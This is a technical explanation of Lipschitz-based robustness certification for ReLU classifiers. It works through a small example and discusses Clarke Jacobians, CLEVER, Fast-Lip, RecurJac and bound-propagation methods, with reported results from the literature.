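A ReLU network has no ordinary gradient where two activation regions meet, but it does have a Clarke Jacobian there. The Clarke Jacobian at a point x is the set of all limits of Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points that approach x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU(t) at t = 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke Jacobian is the interval from 0 to 1. The margin in the worked example has slope 0.5 just left of 0 and slope 1 just right of it, so its Clarke Jacobian at 0 is the interval from 0.5 to 1. Where the function is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

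*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that the local Lipschitz constant on an open region equals the largest norm of any Clarke Jacobian in that region. The proof also follows the line between two points, so the region should again be convex. The theorem covers every Lipschitz function, including those with several outputs, and any input and output norms. The norm of a Jacobian here is the largest output change it produces per unit of input change, which for a single output is the dual norm of the gradient.

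The norm of an average of Jacobians is at most the largest of their norms, so the kinks never raise the maximum, and the differentiable points alone determine L.

### When automatic differentiation returns the wrong slope

Programs compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule from layer to layer. The chain rule is a theorem about smooth functions and can fail at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give a small example:

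I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This equals 2x − x = x for both positive and negative x, so the network computes the identity and its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, a program has to assign a slope to each ReLU. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses 0, so both ReLU terms drop out and it returns a slope of 2. Using 1 instead would give 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is also wrong.

The example depends on two neurons switching at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis define a condition, general position, that rules this out. Each neuron has a set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. For a network with d-dimensional input, general position requires each such set to have dimension d − 1, the intersection of any two to have dimension d − 2, and so on, so that no d + 1 of them share a point. When d = 1, no two neurons may switch at the same input. The identity network violates this at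 0, but the worked example satisfies it, since a1 switches at −2, a2 at 4, b2 at −4 and 0, and b1 nowhere.

For a network in general position, the Clarke Jacobian is exactly the set of results the chain rule can return when the ReLU slope at each kink can be any value between 0 and 1. In the worked example, a slope of 0 for b2 at x = 0 gives 0.5 and a slope of 1 gives 1, and both are in the correct interval. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that almost every network is in general position, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible weights and constants. A tiny change to one added constant usually separates two neurons that switch together.

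However, people do build exceptions deliberately. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) shows how to rewrite max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, with ReLUs. The formula contains ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), which equals h, and its two neurons always switch together. Because PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, the chain rule gives this expression a slope at h = 0 of 0 instead of 1.

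Such errors can make the certified radius too small, but the radius remains valid if the program maximises over the whole ball. The chain rule is correct at almost every input, and those inputs already determine L, so a wrong slope at a kink can only make the maximum too large. In an algorithm meant to compute L exactly, the same error gives a wrong answer.

### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, so the certificate needs no cap at R. Brau and colleagues point out that once the constant is known, certifying an input takes a single forward pass, because the margin is the only other quantity in the formula.

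The simplest global bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. Each matrix can enlarge a change by at most its norm, and a ReLU never enlarges one. In the worked example, with the l-infinity norm at every layer:

- If x changes by 1, a1 and a2 change by at most 1.
- If a1 and a2 change by at most 1, b1 and b2 change by at most 2.
- If b1 and b2 change by at most 2, g changes by at most 4.

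The product is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, and the certified radius is 0.5/4 = 0.125. The norm used for the hidden layers affects the result even though the input is a single number. Using the l2 norm throughout gives a product of about 3.16 and a radius of about 0.158.

The product is too large because the worst cases for consecutive layers may not occur together. The second step, like the interval bounds, ignores the partial cancellation between a1 and a2.

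| Constant | Where it holds | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | All inputs | 4 | 0.125 |
| Exact global constant | All inputs | 2 | 0.25 |
| Exact local constant | Ball of radius up to 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The exact global constant comes from inputs beyond x = 4. These inputs don't affect whether the decision changes near 0, and a local constant excludes them.

The gaps are larger on trained networks. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact local constants with LipMIP, a solver-based method with exponential worst-case running time, and used them to measure the error of other methods. For small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, on l-infinity balls of radius 0.1, the product of layer norms exceeded the exact constant by 213 percent on average. An error of that size reduces g(x0)/L to less than a third of the value the exact constant gives. For networks trained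 on synthetic data with ten inputs, the product was about eleven times the exact constant.

*RecurJac* (Zhang et al.) tracked an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant as the ball grew, on networks with 5 to 10 layers. The bound was much lower for small balls than for large ones, where it levelled off at a value that holds globally and is still orders of magnitude below the product of layer norms. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) found that its local l2 bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrank. If the centre is at a kink, the limit is the largest norm in the Clarke Jacobian there, which is 1 in the worked example.

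Computing the exact local constant is hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it in l1 or l-infinity to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Fast methods such as Fast-Lip and RecurJac therefore compute upper bounds on the constant, with no guarantee that these are close to its true value.

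### CLEVER: an estimate from sampled gradients

The gradient at one input is easy to compute, but the largest gradient norm among sampled inputs in the ball is only a lower bound on L. Underestimating L makes the radius too large. On the digit networks, Jordan and Dimakis found that the largest sampled value was on average 42 percent too low.

CLEVER is meant to correct for the gradients that sampling misses. For each image and rival class, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random inputs and recorded the largest gradient norm in each batch. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, restricts the limiting distribution of such values to three families, one of which, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and uses its upper end as the estimate of L. The score is then min(R, g(x0)/L), as in the certificate.

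The fit passed a standard statistical test for nearly all images, but a good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate. On the digit networks, CLEVER's estimate of L was on average 37 percent too low, which makes the quotient about 59 percent too large. On the synthetic data, the estimate was 28 percent too high.

Some of the scores that Weng and colleagues report cannot be lower bounds on the exact radius. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on the rival class, had an l2 score greater than the distance to an adversarial example they had already found. They note that the differences were fairly small. The differences were larger for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, trained on CIFAR. With the runner-up class as the rival, the average l2 score was 0.599, but an attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262.

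Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case where the estimate fails almost completely. In this case, a staircase function rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before it enters an ordinary, vulnerable network. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the sampled gradients are almost surely zero, as they would be for a constant network, and CLEVER cannot distinguish the two. Rounding this fine hardly changes the network's behaviour, and its adversarial examples remain.

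A staircase with jumps is not Lipschitz, so the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which make the function Lipschitz and allow a ReLU network to represent it exactly. Narrowing the ramps makes the true L very large, but it also brings the chance of sampling a point on any ramp arbitrarily close to zero, so the estimate of L stays at zero.

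Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, addressed non-differentiable input transformations of this kind by computing gradients through a differentiable approximation, and tested the method on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. This can restore useful gradients when the user knows which component hides them. Goodfellow had already argued that users often do not know, because numerical rounding inside a network can also hide gradients without warning. The extended score is still an estimate, so it can help compare networks but cannot certify their robustness.

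### Why an exact constant can still give a loose radius

In the worked example, the exact local constant gives a certified radius of 0.5, but the exact radius r0 is 1. Luo and colleagues write that exact local constants yield "exact certified radii", which this example contradicts if the phrase means r0.

The formula g(x0)/L covers the worst case, in which the margin falls at rate L all the way from x0. Here the largest slope, 1, occurs only to the right of 0, where the margin grows with distance, while the slope to the left, where the margin falls, is 0.5. Because L is a maximum over all positions in the ball and all directions, it does not depend on where the maximum occurs or whether moving that way brings the input closer to a change of decision. Bounding the slope separately on the two halves of the ball would give the exact radius.

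Fast-Lin certified a radius of 2/3 on the same network, even though it approximates a ReLU and the Lipschitz constant here is exact. Its lower bound is an affine function of x, so it distinguishes moving left from moving right.

The certificate is tight when the margin falls at rate L along a shortest path to the decision boundary. This happens if the ball lies in one activation region and reaches the boundary, as it does at the input −0.75 in the worked example. The formula then reduces to the decision distance that Croce and colleagues used.

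Brau and colleagues describe the general case in the l2 norm, where the distance to the decision boundary has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. If a margin with Lipschitz constant 1 has a shorter gradient on part of the path from the boundary to the input, it grows more slowly than the distance there, and the certificate is smaller than the exact radius. Signed distance classifiers are networks designed so that the margin equals the distance to the boundary, which makes the certificate exact. Networks are not ordinarily trained to have this property, so Brau and colleagues warn that a better estimate of L does not by itself make certificates large, and that training must also move the decision boundary away from the inputs.

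### Integrating the constant over growing balls

Part of the loss comes from applying the steepest slope in the whole ball from the very start of the path. A point at distance t from x0 lies in the ball of radius t, so the slope there is at most L(t), the local constant of that smaller ball. Zhang and colleagues use this in the RecurJac paper to prove that, for every x within distance R of x0,

|g(x) − g(x0)| ≤ ∫ L(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to R, ≤ L(R) · R

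The certified radius is then the largest R for which the integral is below g(x0). To compute it, one divides the range of distances into segments and uses the value of L(t) at the outer end of each. L(t) never decreases as the ball grows, so the sum is at least as large as the integral and the certificate remains valid. An upper bound on each L(t) also suffices. Zhang and colleagues used 30 segments in their experiments.

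For the second margin, m, the integral recovers everything that the plain certificate lost. With segments of length 0.1, the constants at the outer ends are 1, 1 and 10:

1. From 0 to 0.1, the margin falls by at most 0.1.
2. From 0.1 to 0.2, it falls by at most another 0.1, which leaves at least 0.8.
3. Beyond 0.2 it falls at a rate of at most 10, so it stays positive for a further 0.08.

The certified radius rises from 0.2 to 0.28, which is the exact radius. The integral is exact here because m decreases at the maximum rate, L(t), at every distance t until it reaches zero.

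In the worked example, the integral does not change the certified radius, because the refinement accounts for how far a steep slope is from x0 but not for its direction. Every ball around 0 includes points to the right of 0, where the slope is 1. L(t) is therefore 1 at every distance up to 4, the integral equals R, and the certified radius is still 0.5.

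## Recursive bounds on the Jacobian: Fast-Lip and RecurJac

The Lipschitz certificate needs an upper bound on the gradient of the margin over a whole ball. Fast-Lip and RecurJac compute one by enclosing each partial derivative between two numbers. Both start from the chain rule, which gives the Jacobian of an n-layer network as a product:

J = Wn D(n−1) W(n−1) … W2 D1 W1

Here Dk is the diagonal matrix of the ReLU slopes in hidden layer k. Each slope is 1 or 0, whereas Fast-Lin's diagonal matrices also contain fractions. The biases affect the derivative only by determining which neurons are on.

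Both methods first compute pre-activation bounds with Fast-Lin, CROWN or a similar method. The weights are fixed, so only the slopes of the uncertain neurons are then unknown. Trying every combination of slopes is infeasible, since 100 uncertain neurons allow about 10^30 patterns.

In the worked example, W3 is the row (1, 1), every entry of W2 is 1, and W1 is the column (1, −0.5). For balls of radius up to 2, only b2 is uncertain. Multiplying the matrices gives J = 0.5 + 0.5s, where s is the slope of b2, so the exact range of the derivative is 0.5 to 1. Fast-Lip and RecurJac multiply the same matrices in steps, and each step can lose precision.

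### Fast-Lip with one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the derivative of output j with respect to input i is a sum over the hidden neurons r:

Σ W2[j,r] · s(r) · W1[r,i]

Let p(r) = W2[j,r] · W1[r,i], the product of the two weights on the path from input i through neuron r to output j. An always-on neuron contributes p(r) and an always-off neuron contributes nothing. An uncertain neuron contributes p(r) when it is on and 0 when it is off. To make the sum as small as possible, we switch on only the uncertain neurons with negative p(r). To make it as large as possible, we switch on only those with positive p(r). Therefore:

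- lower bound = the sum of p(r) over always-on neurons + the sum of the negative p(r) over uncertain neurons
- upper bound = the sum of p(r) over always-on neurons + the sum of the positive p(r) over uncertain neurons

For example, if an always-on neuron has p = 2 and two uncertain neurons have p = −1 and p = 3, the derivative lies between 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 3 = 5. The sum is linear in each slope, so the bounds also hold for slopes between 0 and 1, which the Clarke Jacobian allows at a kink.

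The Lipschitz constant depends on the size of the derivative, so Fast-Lip takes the absolute values of the derivative's lower and upper bounds and keeps the larger. The formula in Luo and colleagues' survey omits the absolute values, so a derivative between −3 and −1 would yield −1 instead of 3. The formula also uses second-layer weights where first-layer weights belong.

For a single Jacobian entry, some choice of slopes attains each bound, but the bounds can still be loose because there may be no input that produces those slopes. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) from the max-pooling formula always has slope 1, but both of its paths have p = 1, so Fast-Lip puts the slope between 0 and 2 on any ball around 0. Fast-Lip does not account for the two neurons never being on together.

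### From entries to a norm

Fast-Lip puts the largest absolute value of each partial derivative into a vector and takes the vector's dual norm. The result is at least as large as the norm of any gradient in the ball, so it is a valid Lipschitz constant. It can be larger than necessary because different entries may reach their maxima under different activation patterns.

Consider a network with two inputs near 0:

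g(x) = ReLU(x2 + 5) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The first neuron is always on and the second is uncertain. If the second neuron has slope s, the gradient is (s, 1 − s), which is (1, 0) or (0, 1) away from the kink. Each entry can reach 1, so Fast-Lip's vector is (1, 1). For an l-infinity ball, the dual norm is the sum of the entries, so Fast-Lip gets 2 instead of the correct constant, 1. For an l2 ball, it gets about 1.41 instead of 1. For an l1 ball, the dual norm is the largest entry, so Fast-Lip gets the correct value, 1.

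In l1, taking the norm never adds an error, because the largest entry is the same whether we maximise over patterns or entries first. In l-infinity, the errors can add up over hundreds of pixels. Computing the largest norm exactly is hard even for one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that finding the largest l1 norm of the gradient is equivalent to Max-Cut, an NP-complete problem about dividing a graph into two parts.

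### Fast-Lip for deeper networks

With more layers, Fast-Lip applies the same idea one layer at a time. Suppose we work from the output towards the input and have reached some hidden layer. Let y(r) be the derivative of the margin with respect to the output of neuron r in that layer, and suppose we know that it lies between L(r) and U(r). The derivative with respect to unit i in the layer before is

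Σ y(r) · s(r) · w(r,i)

where w(r,i) is the weight from unit i to neuron r. The product y(r) · s(r) has the following range:

- If neuron r is always on, it lies between L(r) and U(r).
- If neuron r is always off, it is 0.
- If neuron r is uncertain, it lies between min(L(r), 0) and max(U(r), 0).

Multiplying the range by w(r,i), which swaps its ends if the weight is negative, and summing over r gives bounds for unit i. These bounds become L and U for the next step. The process runs from the last hidden layer back to the input. At the last hidden layer, the derivatives are the margin's weights, so the first step reproduces the formula for one hidden layer.

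On the worked example, the backward calculation takes three steps:

1. The derivatives of the margin with respect to b1 and b2 are both exactly 1.
2. The derivative with respect to a1 is 1 + s, which lies in [1, 2]. The derivative with respect to a2 is also 1 + s and lies in the same interval.
3. The derivative with respect to x is the first of these minus half the second. Its lower bound is 1 − 0.5 · 2 = 0, and its upper bound is 2 − 0.5 · 1 = 1.5.

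Fast-Lip therefore returns [0, 1.5], while the exact range is [0.5, 1]. Fast-Lip's Lipschitz constant is 1.5, so its certified radius is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, the same radius as simple interval bounds on the output gave. The third step loses precision because it lets one derivative be 1 while the other is 2, although both equal 1 + s.

### Working from the output or from the input

We can also multiply the matrices starting with W1, so that the intermediate results are derivatives of hidden neurons with respect to the input. Weng and colleagues list Fast-Lip in this forward order and suggest the backward order to make it faster.

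The backward and forward orders differ in the size of their intermediate results. Each result has one row per output in the backward order, where a margin counts as a single output, and one column per input in the forward order. For a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the backward order computes a row of 1,024 intervals at each hidden layer, while the forward order computes a table of about 800,000. Each forward step between hidden layers therefore takes 784 times as many multiplications. The forward order would need less computation for a network with few inputs and many outputs.

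The order also affects the bounds. Run forwards on the worked example, Fast-Lip is exact:

1. Both first-layer neurons are on, so the derivative of each second-layer pre-activation with respect to x is exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
2. The derivative of the margin is 0.5 + 0.5s, which lies in [0.5, 1].

This gives a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a certified radius of 1/2. The forward order helps because the effects of a1 and a2 partly cancel before the unknown slope enters the calculation. In the backward order, the unknown slope enters first and appears in two intervals, which the next step treats as independent.

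The advantage reverses if the uncertain neuron is near the input. Suppose W1 is the column (1, 1), every entry of W2 is 1, and W3 is the row (1, −0.5). Let one first-layer neuron be uncertain and all the others be on. The backward order now gives [0.5, 1] and the forward order gives [0, 1.5].

The first layers tend to contain less uncertainty because their pre-activation bounds are exact or nearly exact, and the bounds loosen with depth. The forward order therefore tends to be more precise, but the backward order tends to be faster because there are few outputs.

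### How Fast-Lip's bounds change with depth

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lip and Fast-Lin on the same networks, using the set-up described earlier. The table gives the l-infinity radii for both methods and uses Weng and colleagues' layer counts. The CIFAR networks, which classify small colour photographs, have 2,048 neurons per layer when they have five or six layers and 1,024 when they have seven.

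| Network | Product of layer norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0026 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | 0.0187 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.0218 |

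Fast-Lip's radius is 81 percent of Fast-Lin's on the two-layer network, 32 percent on the four-layer network and 6 percent on the seven-layer network. The attack distance on the MNIST networks hardly changes with depth, so the decline comes mostly from looser bounds rather than more vulnerable networks. On the networks with 20 neurons per layer, where the exact radius is known, Fast-Lip certifies 35 percent of that radius with two layers and 21 percent with three.

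Weng and colleagues attribute the decline to the last few layers, where most neurons are likely to be uncertain. Such neurons remove most of the cancellation between positive and negative weights. Once the interval for a derivative contains both positive and negative values, the next step adds up absolute values, and the intervals widen from layer to layer. In the worst case, Fast-Lip's bound is the same as if every weight were replaced with its absolute value and every neuron were left on.

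Weng and colleagues conclude that Fast-Lip outperforms the product of layer norms on deep networks. In l-infinity and l1 it is never worse, because those matrix norms depend only on the absolute values of the weights. In l2, the matrix norm also depends on cancellation between terms of opposite sign, which Fast-Lip may lose. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) lengthens any vector by a factor of 1.41, but the matrix of its absolute values can lengthen a vector by a factor of up to 2. Two of their l2 results contradict their conclusion. On the four-layer MNIST network, the product certified a radius of 0.177 and Fast-Lip only 0.065, and on the six-layer CIFAR network the radii were 0.0108 and 0.0033.

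Fast-Lip does best in l1 on shallow networks:

| MNIST network, l1 norm | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 5.10 | 3.88 | 4.47 |
| 3 layers | 2.26 | 2.60 | 2.92 |
| 4 layers | 0.73 | 1.58 | not feasible |

On the two-layer network, Fast-Lip's radius is 31 percent larger than Fast-Lin's and 14 percent larger than the linear program's. On the two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, its radius was also larger than that of the version that solves a linear program for every hidden neuron (4.86 compared with 4.68). A likely reason is that in l1 Fast-Lip combines the entries into a norm without loss. The advantage disappears with a third layer, and even on two layers Fast-Lip was slower, taking 1.4 seconds per image compared with 0.14 for Fast-Lin.

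### RecurJac: fixing slopes where the sign is known

Fast-Lip discards information when it replaces a derivative by an interval. RecurJac, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this wherever it knows the derivative's sign.

To find an upper bound on the sum of y(r) · s(r) · w(r,i), we can replace the slope s(r) with a fixed number t(r) whenever we know that y(r) is never negative or never positive. If y(r) is never negative and w(r,i) is positive, a larger slope cannot lower the sum, so we set t(r) to the largest possible slope, without needing to know y(r) itself. If w(r,i) is negative instead, we use the smallest possible slope. When y(r) is never positive, these two choices are reversed. For a lower bound, all four choices are reversed.

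Next, RecurJac expands y(r) instead of replacing it by its interval. The derivative y(r) is itself a sum over the neurons q of the following layer, which is one layer closer to the output:

y(r) = Σ y'(q) · s'(q) · v(q,r)

Here y'(q) is the derivative of the margin with respect to the output of neuron q, s'(q) is the slope of that neuron, and v(q,r) is the weight from r to q. Substituting this and changing the order of summation gives

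Σ y(r) · t(r) · w(r,i) = Σ y'(q) · s'(q) · m(q,i)

where m(q,i) = Σ v(q,r) · t(r) · w(r,i), with the sum taken over r. The numbers m(q,i) form a merged weight matrix, which connects unit i directly to the neurons q. The right-hand side is the derivative of a network with one hidden layer fewer, and the same method can bound it. Positive and negative weights cancel inside m(q,i) before any of the remaining unknown slopes can affect them.

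In the worked example, the derivatives with respect to a1 and a2 lie in [1, 2], so both are certainly positive. Their slopes are both 1. RecurJac merges W2 and W1:

1. The merged weight from x to b1 is 1 · 1 + 1 · (−0.5) = 0.5, and the merged weight from x to b2 is also 0.5.
2. The network that remains has one hidden layer, and its derivative is 0.5 + 0.5s.
3. The formula for one hidden layer puts this between 0.5 and 1.

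The Lipschitz constant is 1, which is exact, and the certified radius is 1/2. RecurJac obtains this working backwards, where Fast-Lip certified only 1/3.

The same argument works for other activation functions whose slopes are bounded and never negative. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.3 on the negative side, an uncertain neuron has a slope between 0.3 and 1. For a sigmoid or tanh, the slope is greatest at 0 and falls on either side, so pre-activation bounds also give a range of slopes.

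### Where the sign is unknown

If y(r) might be positive or negative, no single slope is best in every case, so RecurJac uses an interval, as Fast-Lip does. The product y(r) · s(r) lies between L(r) and U(r), each multiplied by the largest possible slope of neuron r. Multiplying this interval by the weight and adding over all such neurons bounds their contribution.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that RecurJac does this even when neuron r is always on. In that case there is no slope to choose, so RecurJac could have merged the weights without loss.

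A change to the worked example shows how much this can loosen the bound. Let the margin be b1 − 2 · b2 plus a constant, with the rest of the network unchanged. The derivatives with respect to a1 and a2 are both 1 − 2s, which lies in [−1, 1], so their signs are unknown. RecurJac adds the intervals and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. But a1 and a2 are always on, and merging would give 0.5 − s, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The resulting Lipschitz constant is three times too large, and RecurJac does no better here than Fast-Lip.

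In larger balls, more neurons are uncertain, so more derivatives have unknown signs. RecurJac's advantage over Fast-Lip is therefore greatest for small balls, although its bounds are never looser than Fast-Lip's in the same direction.

### The algorithm in steps

Let Y(k) be the row of derivatives of the margin with respect to the inputs of layer k. Then Y(n) is the margin's row of last-layer weights, and Y(1) is the gradient we want. RecurJac computes bounds on these rows from the output back to the input:

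1. Compute pre-activation bounds for all hidden neurons, and from them the smallest and largest possible slope of each.
2. Bound Y(n−1) with the formula for one hidden layer.
3. For k = n − 2, and then for each smaller k down to 1, divide the entries of Y(k+1) into those of known sign and those of unknown sign, using the bounds already computed.
4. Bound the contribution of the entries of unknown sign with intervals.
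5. For the entries of known sign, fix the slopes and merge W(k+1) with Wk. This produces one merged matrix for the lower bound and another for the upper bound.
6. Each merged matrix, together with the layers closer to the output, forms a shorter network. Apply steps 3 to 5 to that network, and repeat until only one hidden layer remains. Then use the formula from step 2.
7. Add the contributions to obtain the bounds on Y(k).

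In a four-layer network, bounding Y(3) requires no merging. To bound Y(2), RecurJac merges W3 with W2, which leaves one hidden layer. To bound Y(1), it merges W2 with W1, sorts the entries of Y(3) by sign, and merges W3 with the result. The total is three merges each for the lower and upper bounds. An n-layer network needs (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 merges for each, or 36 with ten layers.

Each lower bound in the recursion needs only lower bounds from the shorter networks, and each upper bound needs only upper bounds, so the number of cases does not keep growing. Zhang and colleagues say the total computation is at most that of Fast-Lip multiplied by the number of layers. Merging multiplies full matrices, which takes more computation than the single rows used in backward Fast-Lip. However, both methods also need pre-activation bounds for every hidden neuron, and computing those already takes many full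 matrix products.

The slopes that RecurJac fixes depend on the signs of one output's derivatives, so it must repeat the calculation for each output. For ten classes, it does the calculation for nine margins per image.

### The forward variant

Transposing the Jacobian reverses the order of its factors:

Jᵀ = W1ᵀ D1 W2ᵀ … D(n−1) Wnᵀ

This is again a product of weight matrices and slopes, so the same algorithm applies. It now starts at the input side, where fewer slopes are unknown. For the modified example with margin b1 − 2 · b2, the forward variant gives the exact interval, [−0.5, 0.5].

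The disadvantage of the forward version is that it has to run once per input rather than once per output, or 3,072 times for a CIFAR image. Zhang and colleagues found that the forward bounds were typically a little tighter than the backward ones. They also implemented a second forward version, which starts its intermediate bounds after the first layer. This saves memory when the first hidden layer has fewer neurons than the network has inputs.

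On a ten-layer CIFAR network whose hidden layers shrink from 2,048 neurons to 128, computing a single local Lipschitz constant on one processor core took 2.4 seconds with Fast-Lip and 10.5 seconds with backward RecurJac. (The paper attributes the 2.4 seconds to Fast-Lin, but Fast-Lin does not compute Lipschitz constants.) The two forward versions took 1 hour and 5 hours. Backward RecurJac took about 4 times as long as Fast-Lip, well below the theoretical limit of 10 times. A small gain in precision rarely justifies hours of computation, especially because a certified radius requires constants for several ball sizes.

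### An extra step for the l-infinity constant

For an l-infinity ball, the Lipschitz constant of the margin is the largest sum of the absolute values of its partial derivatives. Maximizing each absolute value separately and adding the results can overestimate this constant, as in the network with gradient (s, 1 − s). Zhang and colleagues reduce the overestimate with one more merge.

If a partial derivative is never negative, its absolute value is the derivative itself. If it is never positive, its absolute value is the derivative multiplied by −1. The sum of the absolute values over all inputs of known sign is therefore a linear combination of derivatives. The extra step has three parts:

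1. For each first-layer neuron, add its weights from the inputs with non-negative derivatives and subtract its weights from the inputs with non-positive ones. This replaces many columns of W1 by a single column.
2. Run RecurJac on the network with this column as its first layer, and take the upper bound.
3. For each input whose derivative has an unknown sign, add the largest absolute value that its bounds allow.

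In the network with gradient (s, 1 − s), both derivatives lie between 0 and 1, so neither is negative. The always-on neuron's weights, 0 and 1, add up to 1. The uncertain neuron's weights, 1 and −1, add up to 0, so its slope does not affect the bound. The upper bound is therefore 1, the exact constant. Without this step, the bound would be 2.

This step needs only the bounds that RecurJac has already computed. The signs can also be used to prove, for example, that a region contains no stationary points.

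### RecurJac compared with Fast-Lip

Zhang and colleagues compared the l-infinity radii certified by RecurJac and Fast-Lip on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Some networks were trained normally and others adversarially, with perturbations of up to 0.3. The table gives the average radii over 100 images, with RecurJac's first and Fast-Lip's second.

| Network | Runner-up class as rival | Random rival | Least likely class as rival |
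|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, adversarial training | 0.116 / 0.096 | 0.138 / 0.118 | 0.162 / 0.141 |
| 4 layers, adversarial training | 0.0735 / 0.0423 | 0.0860 / 0.0527 | 0.0986 / 0.0642 |
| 4 layers, ordinary training | 0.0210 / 0.0160 | 0.0240 / 0.0188 | 0.0252 / 0.0202 |

On the adversarially trained networks, RecurJac's radii are larger than Fast-Lip's by 15 to 20 percent with three layers and by 54 to 74 percent with four. The gain should grow with depth, because Fast-Lip can lose cancellation at each additional layer that merging preserves. Zhang and colleagues computed RecurJac's radii with their integral over growing balls, so if they used the plain quotient for Fast-Lip, some of the gain comes from the integral rather than the recursion.

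The differences between the Lipschitz constants themselves can be much larger. For small balls, Zhang and colleagues found RecurJac's constants to be up to two orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's, but they tested only one randomly chosen image per dataset, so this difference may not be typical.

Fast-Lin still appears to certify larger radii than RecurJac. Weng and colleagues tested it on MNIST networks with the same stated size and type of adversarial training, also using the runner-up class as the rival. Fast-Lin certified 0.147 with three layers and 0.0958 with four, compared with RecurJac's 0.116 and 0.0735. The two papers may not have used identical networks, but their close Fast-Lip radii for the four-layer network, 0.0413 and 0.0423, suggest that the networks were similar. Bounding the margin directly was therefore the better way to certify a radius on such a network, even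 in 2018.

Shi and colleagues later measured RecurJac's l-infinity constants on small three-layer networks with 16 inputs. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, RecurJac gave 12.38, compared with an exact value of 12.13 and a product of layer norms of 24.31. With 128 neurons per layer, RecurJac gave 47.23, only slightly below the product of 49.39. A tighter method lowered the bound to 28.69, so RecurJac's was at least 65 percent too high. On a three-layer MNIST network, RecurJac averaged 1,091, about a third of the product of layer norms, and took 0.22 seconds per image. RecurJac is therefore fast and can be nearly exact on very small networks, but its bounds can loosen as networks grow wider as well as deeper.

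## Tighter Jacobian bounds by linear relaxation, semidefinite programming and branching

When RecurJac cannot determine a derivative's sign, it replaces the derivative with an interval, which loses any cancellation that might have occurred in a later step. Shi and colleagues replace the interval with a pair of sloping lines, as Fast-Lin and CROWN do for a neuron's output.

### The backward pass as a second network

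The chain rule computes a gradient in steps, much as a network computes its output. In RecurJac's notation, it starts from the last-layer weights, Y(n), and applies Y(k) = Y(k+1) Dk Wk until it reaches the gradient, Y(1). For an l-infinity ball, a final step sums the absolute values of the entries of Y(1) to give the norm.

Shi and colleagues append these steps to the network's computation, so that one graph computes the scores and then the norm. Backward substitution can then bound the norm like any other output. It starts at the norm and expresses it in terms of Y(1), then Y(2), and so on up to Y(n). The entries of Y(n) are known weights, so the result is a number and needs no further minimisation over the ball. The ball affects the result only through the pre-activation bounds, which determine which slopes in Dk are unknown.

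The only operations that need approximation are multiplying a derivative by an unknown slope and taking an absolute value. Multiplying by Wk is linear and needs none. Both approximations require bounds on the entries of Y(k), which the program computes by starting the same substitution at Y(k).

### A derivative times an unknown slope

Let J be one derivative, known to lie between lo and hi, and let s be the slope of an uncertain neuron, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The product Js then lies between 0 and J, so

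min(J, 0) ≤ Js ≤ max(J, 0)

If the sign of J is known, both bounds are already linear. For example, they are 0 and J when J is never negative. If lo is below 0 and hi above it, both bounds have a kink at 0. The upper bound is ReLU(J), and the lower bound is the same graph turned upside down, −ReLU(−J). Shi and colleagues replace each by the line that joins its ends:

lo/(lo − hi) · (J − hi) ≤ Js ≤ hi/(hi − lo) · (J − lo)

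For J between −1.5 and 1.5, the lines are 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75. RecurJac uses the horizontal lines −1.5 and 1.5 instead.

| J | Exact range of Js | Sloping lines | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 to 0 | −1.5 to 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |

The sloping lines are 1.5 apart vertically at every J, and the horizontal lines are 3 apart. When lo and hi differ in size, the gap between the sloping lines varies with J, but the area between them is still half of RecurJac's.

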